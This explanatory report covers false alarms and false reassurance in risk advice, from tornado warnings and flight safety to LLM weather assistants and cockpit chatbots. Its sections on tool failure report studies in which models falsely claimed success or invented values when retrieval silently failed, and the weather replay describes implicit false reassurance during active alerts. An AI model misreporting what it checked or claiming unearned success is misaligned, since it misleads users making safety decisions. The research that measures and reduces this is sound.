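Researchers call the suspected loss of response the *cry wolf effect*. Much of the field evidence comes from tornadoes in the United States, where about three-quarters of the National Weather Service's warnings are false alarms. The warnings can still be justified, because sheltering for a few minutes is a minor inconvenience compared with being hit by a tornado. Under the cost-loss rule, sheltering is therefore worthwhile even when the chance of being hit is low.

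For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues interviewed 804 people by telephone within weeks of 17 severe weather events. People in counties where a larger share of warnings had been false were less likely to have taken protective action; the odds were about 2 percent lower for each additional percentage point. But the number of false alarms people thought they had experienced did not predict whether they acted. Nearly two-thirds rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false.

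If people hardly notice false alarms, it is unclear how false alarms would discourage them. Counties with many false alarms may also differ in other ways that the study did not measure, and only 11 percent of the sampled households responded. Trainor and colleagues urge "significant caution" in interpreting the link.

Lim and colleagues found no such link in four online surveys of more than 4,000 adults in the south-eastern United States. The actual share of false alarms in a respondent's county did not predict whether they reported taking action after a warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to report acting, perhaps because people who pay close attention to warnings both notice more false alarms and take more precautions. Respondents also said they felt relief and gratitude after a false alarm. Fifty-eight percent expected to be more likely to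 listen to future warnings and follow directions, though such expectations are weak evidence of what people will do.

Neither study settles whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter. The average false-alarm ratio in Lim and colleagues' data was about 87 percent, and around 30 percent of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. With so many counties near the top of the scale, the surveys would have had trouble detecting an effect. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas with higher false-alarm ratios, but casualties are only an indirect measure of whether people took shelter.

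In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) varied the number of false alarms directly. Participants decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the overnight low and advice from a decision aid. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports a significant but moderate cry wolf effect among the 354 participants. Lim and colleagues cite the same experiment as evidence against a strong effect, because lowering the false-alarm ratio did not significantly improve compliance. Adding a probability to the warning helped more than reducing false alarms did.

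Bolton and Katok (2018) compared probabilities with plain advice in *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, using a game built on the cost-loss rule. In the main study, 240 students each played 100 rounds. In each round, they chose whether to pay a fixed cost or risk losing 100 tokens. The cost was 25 tokens for some students and 75 for others. Some saw only the probability of a loss, some saw only a recommendation to pay or take the risk, some saw both, and the rest saw neither.

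Plain recommendations worked best when they matched what a player should have done without a forecast. They worked less well when they told players to choose differently, which Bolton and Katok attribute to the cry wolf effect. A recommendation sounds certain, so a player who follows it and turns out not to have needed it has more reason to feel misled. Probabilities were better at persuading players to change their choice, and giving both a recommendation and a probability provided most of the benefits of each. In a follow-up study, explaining how the recommendations worked did little to make up for leaving out the probability.

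The players knew their costs and saw the outcome of every round, but a hiker who cancels may never find out whether a storm reached the ridge. The experiments show that false alarms can weaken people's response to advice, though the field evidence doesn't establish how large the effect is outside the laboratory. The studies tested official warnings and simple decision aids, so they can't show how often an LLM-based assistant raises false alarms.

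### When the precaution carries its own risk

The cost-loss rule assumes that the precaution removes the danger. Often it only reduces the danger or replaces it with another. If a precaution changes the probability of a loss from p to q, it is worth taking when

(p − q) × L > C

If q is higher than p, the precaution makes the loss more likely and isn't worth taking even if it is free.

Driving to avoid a flight is usually a precaution of this kind. The latest worldwide estimate, by MIT researchers, is one death for every 13.7 million passenger boardings from 2018 to 2022 (*Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, MIT News, August 2024). In the two safest groups of countries, the risk was about one in 80 million.

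More recent figures are per flight rather than per boarding, so they aren't directly comparable. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, put its measure of fatality risk at 0.17 per million flights in 2025, up from 0.06 in 2024 and above the five-year average of 0.12. Two crashes, Air India 171 and PSA Airlines 5342, accounted for more than 77 percent of the year's deaths on board. Fatal crashes are so rare that one or two can change a year's figure a lot, so an average over several years is a better guide for someone deciding whether to board.

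*Comparative Risk Metrics for U.S. Commercial Aviation* (Berezovski, 2026) compares flying with driving, using American data from the past decade. AviationPros reports the results as 1.1 deaths per 100 billion miles on commercial flights and 6.9 per billion miles in cars and other light vehicles, which makes the road rate about 600 times as high. Berezovski's research centre receives funding from Boeing, although the university says Boeing took no part in the study.

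A rate per mile can make a short flight look safer than it is, because much of the danger comes during take-off and landing. Flying is still safer than driving if we use the risk per boarding instead. At Berezovski's rate, a 200-mile drive carries about a one in 725,000 chance of death, roughly 19 times the worldwide risk of boarding a plane. An assistant that tells a nervous passenger to drive "to be on the safe side" is therefore recommending the riskier option. The flying figures are averages for airlines and don't apply to private pilots, whose risks are different.

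The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many Americans made this mistake after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They flew less, and some drove instead. He estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths over the following year, roughly six times the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes.

The size of the effect is uncertain, with estimates for the last three months of 2001 alone ranging from 353 to 1,018 extra deaths. A published criticism, *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents*, argued that the study's design could not properly test Gigerenzer's hypothesis and raised the possibility of an *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group totals. National figures can show that flying fell while driving and road deaths rose, but not that the people who avoided flying were the ones who drove more, or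 that the extra deaths occurred on those journeys.

The danger of avoiding a flight depends on what the passenger does instead. Someone who replaces a business trip with a video call avoids both the small risk of flying and the larger risk of driving. Fear of one kind of transport also doesn't always push people into cars. Ayton, Murray and Hampton (2019) note in *Terrorism, dread risk and bicycle accidents* that Spaniards avoided trains after the Madrid bombings of March 2004, but neither car travel nor fatal road accidents increased.

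## What the assistant can see: weather data, official alerts and missing information

The cost-loss rule needs a probability, which a chat assistant seldom works out itself. Developers collected its training text months or years earlier, so the text may describe a typical August afternoon on Mount Shasta, but not this afternoon. For today's weather, the software around the model has to fetch data and add it to the user's question. Whether a user should believe the answer, especially a reassuring one, depends on what the software fetched.

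### From the question to the reply

*False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) describes these steps for Stormwise, an open-source program that supplies voice assistants with advice on preparing for severe weather. Fadurudeen is an independent researcher who built Stormwise himself. Commercial assistants may arrange the steps differently.

When a user asks about a place, Stormwise looks up its coordinates. It then sends two requests at once, one to the weather data service Open-Meteo for current conditions and one to the US National Weather Service for any official alerts in force there. It passes the results to Claude with standing instructions. Claude has to fill in a form with the main concern, a severity rating from "none" to "extreme", a list of preparations and its reasoning.

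Information can go missing at every step. Mount Shasta is the name of both a volcano and a small city more than 10,000 feet below its summit, so a lookup could return the weather for the wrong one. Stormwise passes on each alert's name, severity, urgency, area and headline, but leaves out the full description and official instructions, so Claude may know that a flood warning exists without having the text that explains the danger. Stormwise fetches current conditions but no forecast, which leaves alerts as its only information about future weather. A hiker deciding at breakfast whether to set out would also need a forecast for the afternoon.

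### Who makes the forecast

When an assistant retrieves a forecast, the LLM is normally putting another model's numbers into words. Traditional weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern it. AI weather models start from the same information but apply relationships learned from decades of past weather, as Wallace Hogsett of the US National Hurricane Center explains in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*. AI weather models are not chatbots, so their successes don't show that a chatbot can forecast the weather, though they are a reason to trust a forecast that a chatbot passes on accurately.

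AI weather models are now good enough for the main forecasting centres to use. In July 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF, 2025) began running an AI system that produces 51 slightly different forecasts at a time, alongside its physics-based system. It reported gains of up to 20 percent on many measures, including surface temperature. NOAA, the US agency that includes the National Weather Service, has since deployed its own AI models. According to insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025), one of them needs 0.3 percent of the computing resources of its physics-based counterpart, and predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better but their intensity worse.

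Other AI models forecast both the track and the intensity of storms well. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) found that Google DeepMind's model predicted the tracks of Atlantic storms in 2025 slightly better than the National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, from 12 to 72 hours ahead. The model also beat the official intensity forecasts at most forecast periods that season, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the model was ahead on tracks again, in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

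Hogsett still urges people to follow the official forecast, which he calls the most skilful and consistent over many storms. The 2025 results don't fully support that claim for short-range Atlantic tracks. But forecasters can compare several models that make different kinds of errors, while someone reading a chatbot's answer may not know which model it came from.

### Weather that breaks records

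A weather model's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it does on the rare days when a forecast matters most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, tested several AI models against ECMWF's leading physics-based model on heat, cold and wind that broke local records in 2018 and 2020. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better overall, but the physics-based model forecast the record-breaking events better at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records, and their errors were larger when a record was broken by a wider margin. Zhang and colleagues concluded that these models have trouble forecasting weather more extreme than anything in their training data.

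Two preprints from October 2026 dispute this conclusion. The AI models in Zhang and colleagues' test each produced a single forecast, and their training pushed that forecast towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36 or 42 degrees. A model trained this way would forecast 39, which would look too low if the temperature reached 42, even if the forecast was based on the correct odds.

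Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, compared *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that show a range of outcomes. Between 39 and 45 percent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every forecast in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for Google's WeatherNext 2. After a standard statistical correction, the physics-based ensemble matched the AI models on this measure, but the AI models still did better on scores that also penalise false alarms. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, found a similar AI advantage for record heat and cold, but the advantage for wind shrank as the records became more extreme and the forecasts reached further ahead.

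Each preprint tested ensembles on only one year, and the scoring method can affect the ranking. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) notes that such comparisons often use different datasets, definitions of an extreme event and measures of accuracy. ECMWF's own evaluators, Gascón, Haiden and Vannière, still called the ability of AI models to predict extremes an open question in *Forecasting extremes* (2026).

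Accuracy also depends on terrain. *Comparing AIFS and high-resolution IFS (4.4km) simulations for 2-m temperature extremes* (Gascon, 2026) found that ECMWF's AI model performed very well on mountain tops but badly in valleys at night, and that it raised many false alarms about extreme warmth. A climber's summit forecast could therefore be better than the forecast for her valley campsite. None of the three studies of record-breaking weather tested forecasts of thunderstorms, which are what worries the hiker under building clouds.

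### Replaying real alerts

An assistant can't use even a perfect forecast if its software never fetches it. During a flash flood warning in Tucson, Arizona, Fadurudeen compared Stormwise with a version that received only the season and current conditions. The reduced version reported no active alerts, although the National Weather Service had issued two.

He then measured how often this happens. Over four days in October 2026, he recorded official alerts and weather conditions in 67 cities and used them to build 117 replayable cases. An alert was in force in 69 cases, 32 were in the United States with no alert, and 16 were outside the area the National Weather Service covers. He ran every case through five versions of the system, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, and read all 342 replies to the alert cases with the version labels hidden. He counted a reply as false reassurance if it denied that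 there was an alert or a hazard.

| Version | False reassurance during an alert | Any alarm in a quiet case | Alarm rated moderate or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, with alerts | 0 of 66 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Alerts, neutral prompt | 0 of 69 | 28 of 32 | 1 of 32 |
| No alerts, neutral prompt | 26 of 69 | 31 of 32 | 15 of 32 |
| No alerts, instruction to disclose the gap | 31 of 69 | 32 of 32 | 15 of 32 |

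The fifth version sent Claude only a plain question about how to prepare in the named place. In every alert case, Claude replied by asking what the user was preparing for, so it gave neither reassurance nor help. The full system has 66 replies because three of its requests failed, which left those users with no guidance.

The second and third rows show the effect of the alerts most clearly, because the two versions differed only in the alerts. With alerts, false reassurance fell from 38 percent of replies to none, although 0 in 69 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 5 percent.

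No reply repeated the flat denial that Fadurudeen had seen in Tucson. All the false reassurance was implicit, in replies that described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat. The model had information only about the current weather, so such a reply could describe it accurately and still mislead a user if the alert was for a flood expected that evening.

In the fourth version, Fadurudeen instructed the model to state that it had no access to live alerts and to direct users to official sources. Only 12 of the 69 replies disclosed the lack of access, and 31 still gave false reassurance, up from 26. That increase is small enough to be chance, so the instruction may not have done any harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

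### Alarms in quiet cases

Even with access to official alerts, the model raised alarms when no alert was in force. With the neutral prompt, it reported some danger in 87.5 percent of the quiet cases. Nearly all these alarms were "minor", and only one case in 32 was rated moderate or higher. A minor alarm that leads someone to charge a torch does little harm, but frequent minor alarms could weaken people's response to a real one.

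The versions without alerts did much worse. They rated nearly half of the quiet cases as moderate and gave false reassurance in more than a third of the cases with a real alert. Both errors can occur together because Fadurudeen measured false alarms by the severity rating and false reassurance by the content of the reply. Neither the rating nor the content reliably showed whether an official alert was in force.

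One sentence in the full system's instructions told the model to say so briefly if there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. In a follow-up test, Fadurudeen added only this sentence to the version with alerts and a neutral prompt, and alarms in quiet cases fell from 28 of 32 to 10. Removing it from the full system raised alarms only from none to one. The sentence therefore helps in a sparse prompt, but something else in the full system also prevents false alarms, and he has not identified what.

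### How much the replay can show

The results come from one model and one system over a few days in late October. Fadurudeen's computer was asleep for 77 percent of the recording period, so it probably missed many short-lived warnings, such as those for flash floods and tornadoes. No alert in the final set had the highest severity, "extreme", and only nine were "severe". Some cases shared a weather event, which leaves 59 independent events. The replay doesn't show how an assistant behaves when a tornado is approaching, and Fadurudeen did not score whether the advice was sound.

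He also built the system he was testing and labelled the replies alone. He first judged that 6 of the full system's 66 replies gave false reassurance. When he applied more detailed categories, the count fell to zero because those six replies had named the alert or hazard. Some of them had played it down, which he now counted separately.

That distinction may not matter to a user who hears that a flood warning is nothing much to worry about. If we also count replies that played down the alert or dealt with the wrong hazard as failures, the full system failed in 7 of 66 cases and the version with alerts and a neutral prompt failed in 3 of 69. Without alerts, failures rise to 52 of 69, or 47 of 69 with the instruction to disclose. The alerts still help a lot, and the instruction to disclose still makes little difference.

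Fadurudeen identified 57 cases of false reassurance by reading the replies by hand. An automated search for reassuring phrases found only 4 of them. The search results also suggested that the instruction to disclose had cut false reassurance from 22 to 6 percent, so a developer who relied on them would have released a fix that didn't work.

### When an instruction to be open does help

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Failure-Transparent Agents* that a similar instruction worked. They gave six models 100 invented tasks in which a tool had already failed, for example because a web page had timed out or an attachment was missing. Each model received the user's request and a record of the failure. The researchers then checked whether its reply falsely claimed success, such as having verified a page that never loaded.

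With ordinary instructions, the models falsely claimed success in 22.8 percent of replies. An instruction to disclose the limitation and make no unsupported claims reduced this to 9.3 percent. Zhu and colleagues also tested what they call an *evidence contract*, which required each reply to state the task's status, the evidence, the limitation and the next action. False claims fell to 0.8 percent, and the share of useful replies rose from 75 to 99 percent.

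The plain instruction worked much better on some models than on others. It cut false claims from 34 to 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5 to 20.5 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3. Under ordinary instructions, the first three models tested made most of their false claims when the user demanded a definite choice or asked them to hide the failure, and almost none in the neutral tasks. Every task involved a failure, so the experiment can't show whether the evidence contract would make a model doubt a tool that had worked.

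The clearest difference from the weather replay is that Zhu and colleagues' models had evidence that something had failed, while Fadurudeen's model received no alerts and no error message. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values with tools that always failed. When the tool reported an error, the model never invented a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the tool reported success but returned unusable data, the model did one or the other in up to 45 percent of replies, depending on the kind of failure.

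This may explain part of the contrast, but not all of it. In the fourth version of the replay, the instructions did tell the model that it couldn't see live alerts, and it still gave false reassurance. The form it had to fill in may have contributed, because the severity scale ran from "none" to "extreme" and had no setting for "unknown".

Sethi and colleagues' most successful remedy supports that guess. They required the model to label the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, and dishonest replies fell from 14.1 to 0.9 percent. Instructions to check the data without such a label reduced them only to between 4.5 and 6.5 percent. Nobody has yet tested whether adding an "unknown" setting to the weather form would have the same effect.

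### A ground stop at Dallas-Fort Worth

In KSFR's *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray*, a journalist describes how this kind of error can reach a traveller. The journalist was flying to Dallas-Fort Worth when a thunderstorm in north Texas diverted the flight to Memphis. After they landed, the man in the next seat asked Gemini whether the airport had a *ground stop*, an order that holds flights bound for an airport at their departure points. Gemini replied that "according to the latest information" there was none.

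The journalist searched the web and learned from a Federal Aviation Administration page that all flights into and out of the airport had been halted. Seconds later, a flight attendant announced the ground stop. The man muttered, "well that's not the information I'm getting." The journalist thought he seemed to trust Gemini more than the flight attendant.

This is one person's recollection, and it doesn't show what Gemini had consulted. Gemini may have read an old page, found a current one that was slow to update, or not looked at all. The phrase "latest information" fits all three cases because it gives no source or time. The man could do nothing about the ground stop from his seat in Memphis, so believing Gemini probably did him little harm. The same answer could have caused more trouble for a private pilot about to take off for Dallas.

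### "No alert found" and "alerts not checked"

"No alert found" means the assistant checked a source that would have listed an alert and saw none. "Alerts not checked" means it doesn't know whether there is an alert. Fadurudeen recommends that assistants make clear which applies.

An empty list of alerts can mean that no alerts are active or that the service doesn't cover the location, and software can easily confuse the two. The National Weather Service doesn't cover Canada, so it has no alerts for Calgary, however bad the weather is there. For such places, Stormwise tells the model that the location is unsupported instead of passing on an empty list. The model also needs to be told when a request fails or its copy of the list is out of date.

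Whether the assistant has checked can reverse a decision. For the local hiker with the 2 percent threshold, no warning from an assistant that has checked means a 1.2 percent chance of a storm, so she should go. If it hasn't checked, her risk is still 5 percent and she should cancel or, better, take a minute to look at the official forecast herself.

Alerts that the software finds may also need checking. An early version of Fadurudeen's dataset included ten tsunami warnings, all of them nationwide tests. The National Weather Service labels such messages as tests, but Stormwise did not read the label. Fadurudeen noticed the problem only because Claude had recognised one of the warnings as a test.

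Even when an assistant's list of alerts is current and complete, an empty list doesn't establish that an activity is safe. A list that is empty at seven in the morning may include an alert by three in the afternoon. An ordinary thunderstorm can also kill a hiker on an exposed ridge, even if its hail and wind don't meet the National Weather Service's criteria for a severe thunderstorm warning.

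## Flight decisions: a tested warning system and a general chatbot

When another aircraft comes dangerously close, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) instructs airline pilots to climb or descend. They must almost always comply, even if an air traffic controller has ordered the opposite. Some pilots now use a chatbot to prepare for a flight, but no rule requires them to follow its advice. The reasons for deferring to TCAS are a useful standard for judging how far a pilot should rely on a chatbot.

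### How TCAS produces an instruction

TCAS uses transponders, the radio devices that identify aircraft to ground radar. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains the steps. An onboard computer signals the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out each one's distance, altitude and closing speed. It then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Two aircraft 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots, or 10 nautical miles a minute, have 48 seconds.

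Above 20,000 feet, the first warning comes at 48 seconds. The crew hears "traffic, traffic" and should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet, because the display isn't precise enough and the other crew might move the same way. At 35 seconds, TCAS issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilots should be climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute within five seconds.

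TCAS chooses a direction by comparing the likely results of climbing and descending. According to FAA slides on the system, it aims for a vertical gap of 300 to 700 feet. If only one direction would achieve that gap, TCAS selects it. If both would, TCAS selects the one that keeps the aircraft from crossing the other aircraft's altitude.

When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two computers coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. In half a minute at 1,500 feet a minute, each aircraft moves up to 750 feet, which adds as much as 1,500 feet of vertical separation. If one crew goes the wrong way at the same rate, the separation doesn't increase.

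### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet flying west and a DHL cargo Boeing flying north were both at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A single controller in Zurich was responsible for both planes while his colleague rested, and he was moving between two screens to deal with a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled his visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger could not reach him.

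The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Tupolev's copilot objected, "It says 'climb'." The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The controller repeated his order and told them the other aircraft was ahead and to the right, when it was coming from the left. The Boeing's pilot followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

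The Tupolev's crew were following their manual, which called the controller's instructions "the most important tool" for avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control. The Boeing's operator had based its manual on FAA guidance, which was clear that crews should follow the advisory. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), listed the late order and the Tupolev's descent against the advisory as the immediate causes. It also attributed the collision to incomplete and contradictory regulations and to the Swiss air navigation company's tolerance of single-controller night shifts.

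The BFU pointed out that when the Tupolev's crew received an instruction to climb, the Boeing's crew had very likely received one to descend. The Tupolev's crew overlooked this. The copilot could have argued that the Boeing was probably about to descend into their path, which was a much stronger reason to stop descending than a conflict between the warning system's instruction and the controller's.

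### What the rule now requires

The BFU recommended in October 2002 that pilots should have to follow TCAS whatever the controller ordered. The UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* now requires pilots to respond to an advisory immediately, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. ACAS is the international name for systems like TCAS. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

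The rule has an exception when following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, specifies that warnings of a stall, sudden wind changes or approaching ground take precedence. Seeing the other aircraft does not qualify as an exception, because pilots can misjudge distance and direction, particularly at night, and the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Pilots must set aside both their own view of the traffic and the controller's, but they must still judge whether the exception applies, so even this rule does not require full preemption.

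Crews often fail to follow advisories. Drozdowski and Michalski, in *What's Going On Up There?*, assessed nine million flight hours for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. They classified 38 percent of advisories as followed, while in 58 percent of cases pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international controllers' federation, puts the share of opposite manoeuvres at 34 percent. Responses had improved markedly by 12 seconds after the advisory, but almost a third were still wrong.

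In some of these failures, pilots responded too weakly rather than refusing to comply. According to FlightGlobal, about half of the pilots who received a climb or descend instruction did not reach the required rate. Eurocontrol acknowledged that radar data could not directly show whether safety had suffered. Learmount, however, describes a later near miss that resembled Überlingen. A Boeing 767 crew followed a controller's order to climb instead of an advisory to descend, while an Airbus crew followed their advisory to climb. The aircraft missed each other by 400 feet vertically and half a kilometre horizontally.

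### Why pilots should defer to TCAS

TCAS has the narrow task of finding a vertical manoeuvre that avoids another aircraft, using a few quantities that it measures itself. It works independently of the controllers' ground systems, as RASG-PA's *Use of TCAS* notes, so an overloaded controller or a broken telephone does not affect its calculation. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol puts the TCAS advisory first because TCAS measurements are faster and more accurate than the controller's radar, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending quickly.

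Regulators certify the equipment, and engineers have looked systematically for ways it could fail. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes simulations it ran with the FAA to find the limits of the system's logic. TCAS can reverse its instructions during an encounter, but European researchers found that it did not always do this well when one crew disobeyed, as happened at Überlingen. There, it only told both crews to climb or descend faster. The FAA says a later version, 7.1, improves the reversals. People could find and correct this weakness because the system's logic is fixed and they can test it repeatedly.

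Lack of time is another reason to defer. A pilot who spends ten of the available 35 seconds comparing sources may leave too little time for the manoeuvre, even if he chooses correctly. Pilots therefore have to learn in training which source to obey.

Pilots would need a common rule to coordinate their manoeuvres even if TCAS were no more accurate than the controller. Had the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended as it did, the aircraft would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. They would also have separated if both crews had obeyed TCAS. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A pilot who weighs the advisory against other evidence may therefore reach a reasonable conclusion and still cause a collision, because the other pilot reached a different one.

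Few of these reasons apply to a chatbot that helps a pilot plan a flight. The chatbot answers questions on any subject, the pilot may not know what data it used, and last year's test results may not apply to this year's model. Another pilot's safety does not usually depend on both pilots following the same chatbot. A pilot planning on the ground also has time to check the answer.

### A chatbot in the simulator

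In *A Pilot Study*, a 2025 workshop paper, Arnold, Robertson and colleagues randomly assigned 23 pilots to fly a simulated aircraft with one of two assistants. One was Claude 3 Opus, a chatbot that answered typed or spoken questions and could draw on a library of aircraft manuals, flying videos and airport information. The other was LISA, an alerting system the researchers had built. LISA read the simulated aircraft's instruments, compared the flight with past accidents and gave short warnings without being asked.

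The pilots had to take off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, in a fully loaded Beech G36, a small propeller aircraft. The researchers set the temperature to 39°C, which thinned the air so much that the aircraft performed as though it were at about 14,000 feet. In the first scenario, the engine was also partly failing and turned at 2,500 revolutions per minute, when it should have reached at least 2,650 on take-off. To pass, the pilot had to notice this and abandon the take-off.

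None of the pilots with the chatbot passed. They all took off, lost control and crashed. With LISA, 80 percent passed.

In the second scenario, the engine worked, but the wind favoured a runway that sloped uphill towards a canyon with no way out. The aircraft also needed its flaps up for take-off in those conditions, contrary to what most pilots learn in training aircraft. Flaps are movable wing panels that add lift but also drag. Pilots had two attempts to climb to 14,500 feet, high enough to clear the mountains. All the pilots with LISA succeeded, compared with 36 percent of those with the chatbot.

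Nine of the eleven pilots with the chatbot did not use it in the second scenario. The other two received wrong advice about the flaps, which contributed to their crashes. The correct setting was in the aircraft's manual, which was in the chatbot's library. Arnold and colleagues think the model applied a rule that suits most training aircraft but not this one. They describe how its answer settled a pilot's doubts. Without that false reassurance, the pilot might have opened the manual.

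### How far the simulator result goes

The results include only pilots who chose to fly. The chatbot group had eleven, and LISA's 80 percent probably means eight of ten. If the choice of assistant made no difference, gaps this large would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time in either scenario, so the small sample is not the study's main weakness. It does leave the size of the effect uncertain, since four successes in eleven are compatible with a true success rate from about 11 to 69 percent.

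A more serious problem is that no group flew without an assistant. The pilots who crashed in the first scenario might have crashed without the chatbot too. In the second scenario, the nine pilots who ignored the chatbot are the closest thing to a control group. If both of the pilots who used it were among the seven who failed, then four of the other nine succeeded. LISA's perfect record is still much better than that, but the evidence that the chatbot made pilots less safe comes from only two people.

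The assistants differed in more than their use of a language model. LISA could read the engine's speed, while the chatbot had only the names of the aircraft and airports and what the pilot told it. A pilot who hasn't noticed that the engine is weak has no reason to ask about it. The first scenario may therefore show the effects of missing data and of waiting to be asked, much as Stormwise gave false reassurance when it had no access to official alerts.

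The choice of test also favoured LISA. Its developers built it on accident reports and then tested it in scenarios modelled on real accidents. Its warnings covered the dangerous runway and the flap setting, which were the hazards in the second scenario. Every flight in the experiment was dangerous, so an assistant that told every pilot to abandon every take-off would have scored 100 percent in the first scenario. The results therefore can't show how often LISA would raise false alarms on ordinary flights.

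A small Stanford project suggests that giving a language model live data might help. In *LeRAAT*, Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues (2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320, so that it received the aircraft's warnings, flight data, manuals and weather at nearby airports. Three professional pilots flew two emergencies: a suspected fuel leak and a hydraulic failure during an approach. They liked how the system compared possible landing airports, and those who followed its advice resolved the problems faster.

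Schlichting and colleagues caution that speed is not necessarily a measure of success, and they had no comparison group. The project doesn't establish that the advice was reliable, but it shows that Arnold and colleagues tested only one way of putting a language model in a cockpit. Their result therefore should not count against every other design.

### Newer models and aviation rules

Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, and later models answer aviation questions more accurately. *Pre-Flight* (Brooker and Hughes, 2026) tested 44 models on 300 multiple-choice questions. As of 29 June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the top score, 82.7 percent. The top score in early 2025 was about 75 percent. Brooker and Hughes compare the 2026 result with an expert score of around 95 percent.

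That gap is less certain than it looks. The expert score comes from a quiz at a conference stand, where self-selected visitors answered some of the questions under uncontrolled conditions. Some answers in the key were also wrong. On certain questions about US regulations, nearly all the models chose the same option, which the key marked wrong but which matched the regulation better than the key's own answer. Brooker and Hughes corrected two such answers and marked others for review. Every model tested on the current version got the same nine questions wrong. Even if the key were wrong on all nine, GPT-5.5 would gain only three points.

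About half the questions concern ground operations at airports, and most of the rest cover international and American regulations. The test deliberately leaves out safety-critical functions, so a high score would not show that a model can advise a pilot during take-off. The models could not search any documents, so their scores may understate what an assistant with the right manual could do.

Like the flap advice, another mistaken answer was sensible in general but wrong for the particular manual. The question was where ground staff must place safety cones around an arriving aircraft. Nearly every model chose a cone at each wingtip, which is common practice, but the source manual required a cone under the tail. A pilot is unlikely to catch this kind of error by checking whether the answer sounds plausible, since the pilot may have learned the same general practice.

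### Pilots' choices and a model's choices

A model needs a suitable attitude to risk, as well as knowledge of the manuals, before it can recommend a flight. In *Improving Decision-Making of Civilian and Military Pilots Under Pressure* (Linköping University's press), De Morais, Giollo and colleagues gave six hypothetical choices to 36 professional pilots, 36 people with no flying experience and one language model. Three were about flying: whether to turn off the weather radar, whether to proceed despite a risk of serious failure, and whether to keep to a route through a storm that might damage the aircraft.

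The model chose the risky option every time, while no pilot chose it in any of the three cases. Among non-pilots, 22 percent would have turned off the radar, 31 percent would have proceeded and 47 percent would have stayed on course through the storm.

All 36 pilots did take a risk in one abstract question, choosing a gamble that might reduce the losses over a guaranteed number of deaths. De Morais and colleagues suggest that training teaches pilots to treat some hazards as unacceptable instead of calculating the odds each time. In another question, a rescue crew with 20 people on board could return safely or try to save 30 more, with a 50 percent chance of losing everyone. All the pilots chose to return, while the model chose the attempt. The attempt would save 25 people on average, compared with 20 for returning, but it puts at risk people whom the crew has already rescued and is responsible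 for.

The comparison is weak evidence about today's chatbots. The researchers used Phi-3-Mini, a small model that they trained further on aviation texts and ran on their own computers. They treated it as a single case, so its "100 percent" on each question is one answer. They also report a statistically significant difference between the model and the pilots, with p-values below 0.005, but the test they used cannot produce a p-value below about 0.027 when comparing one answer with 36. The experiment shows that one small model made choices no pilot made, but larger assistants might choose differently.

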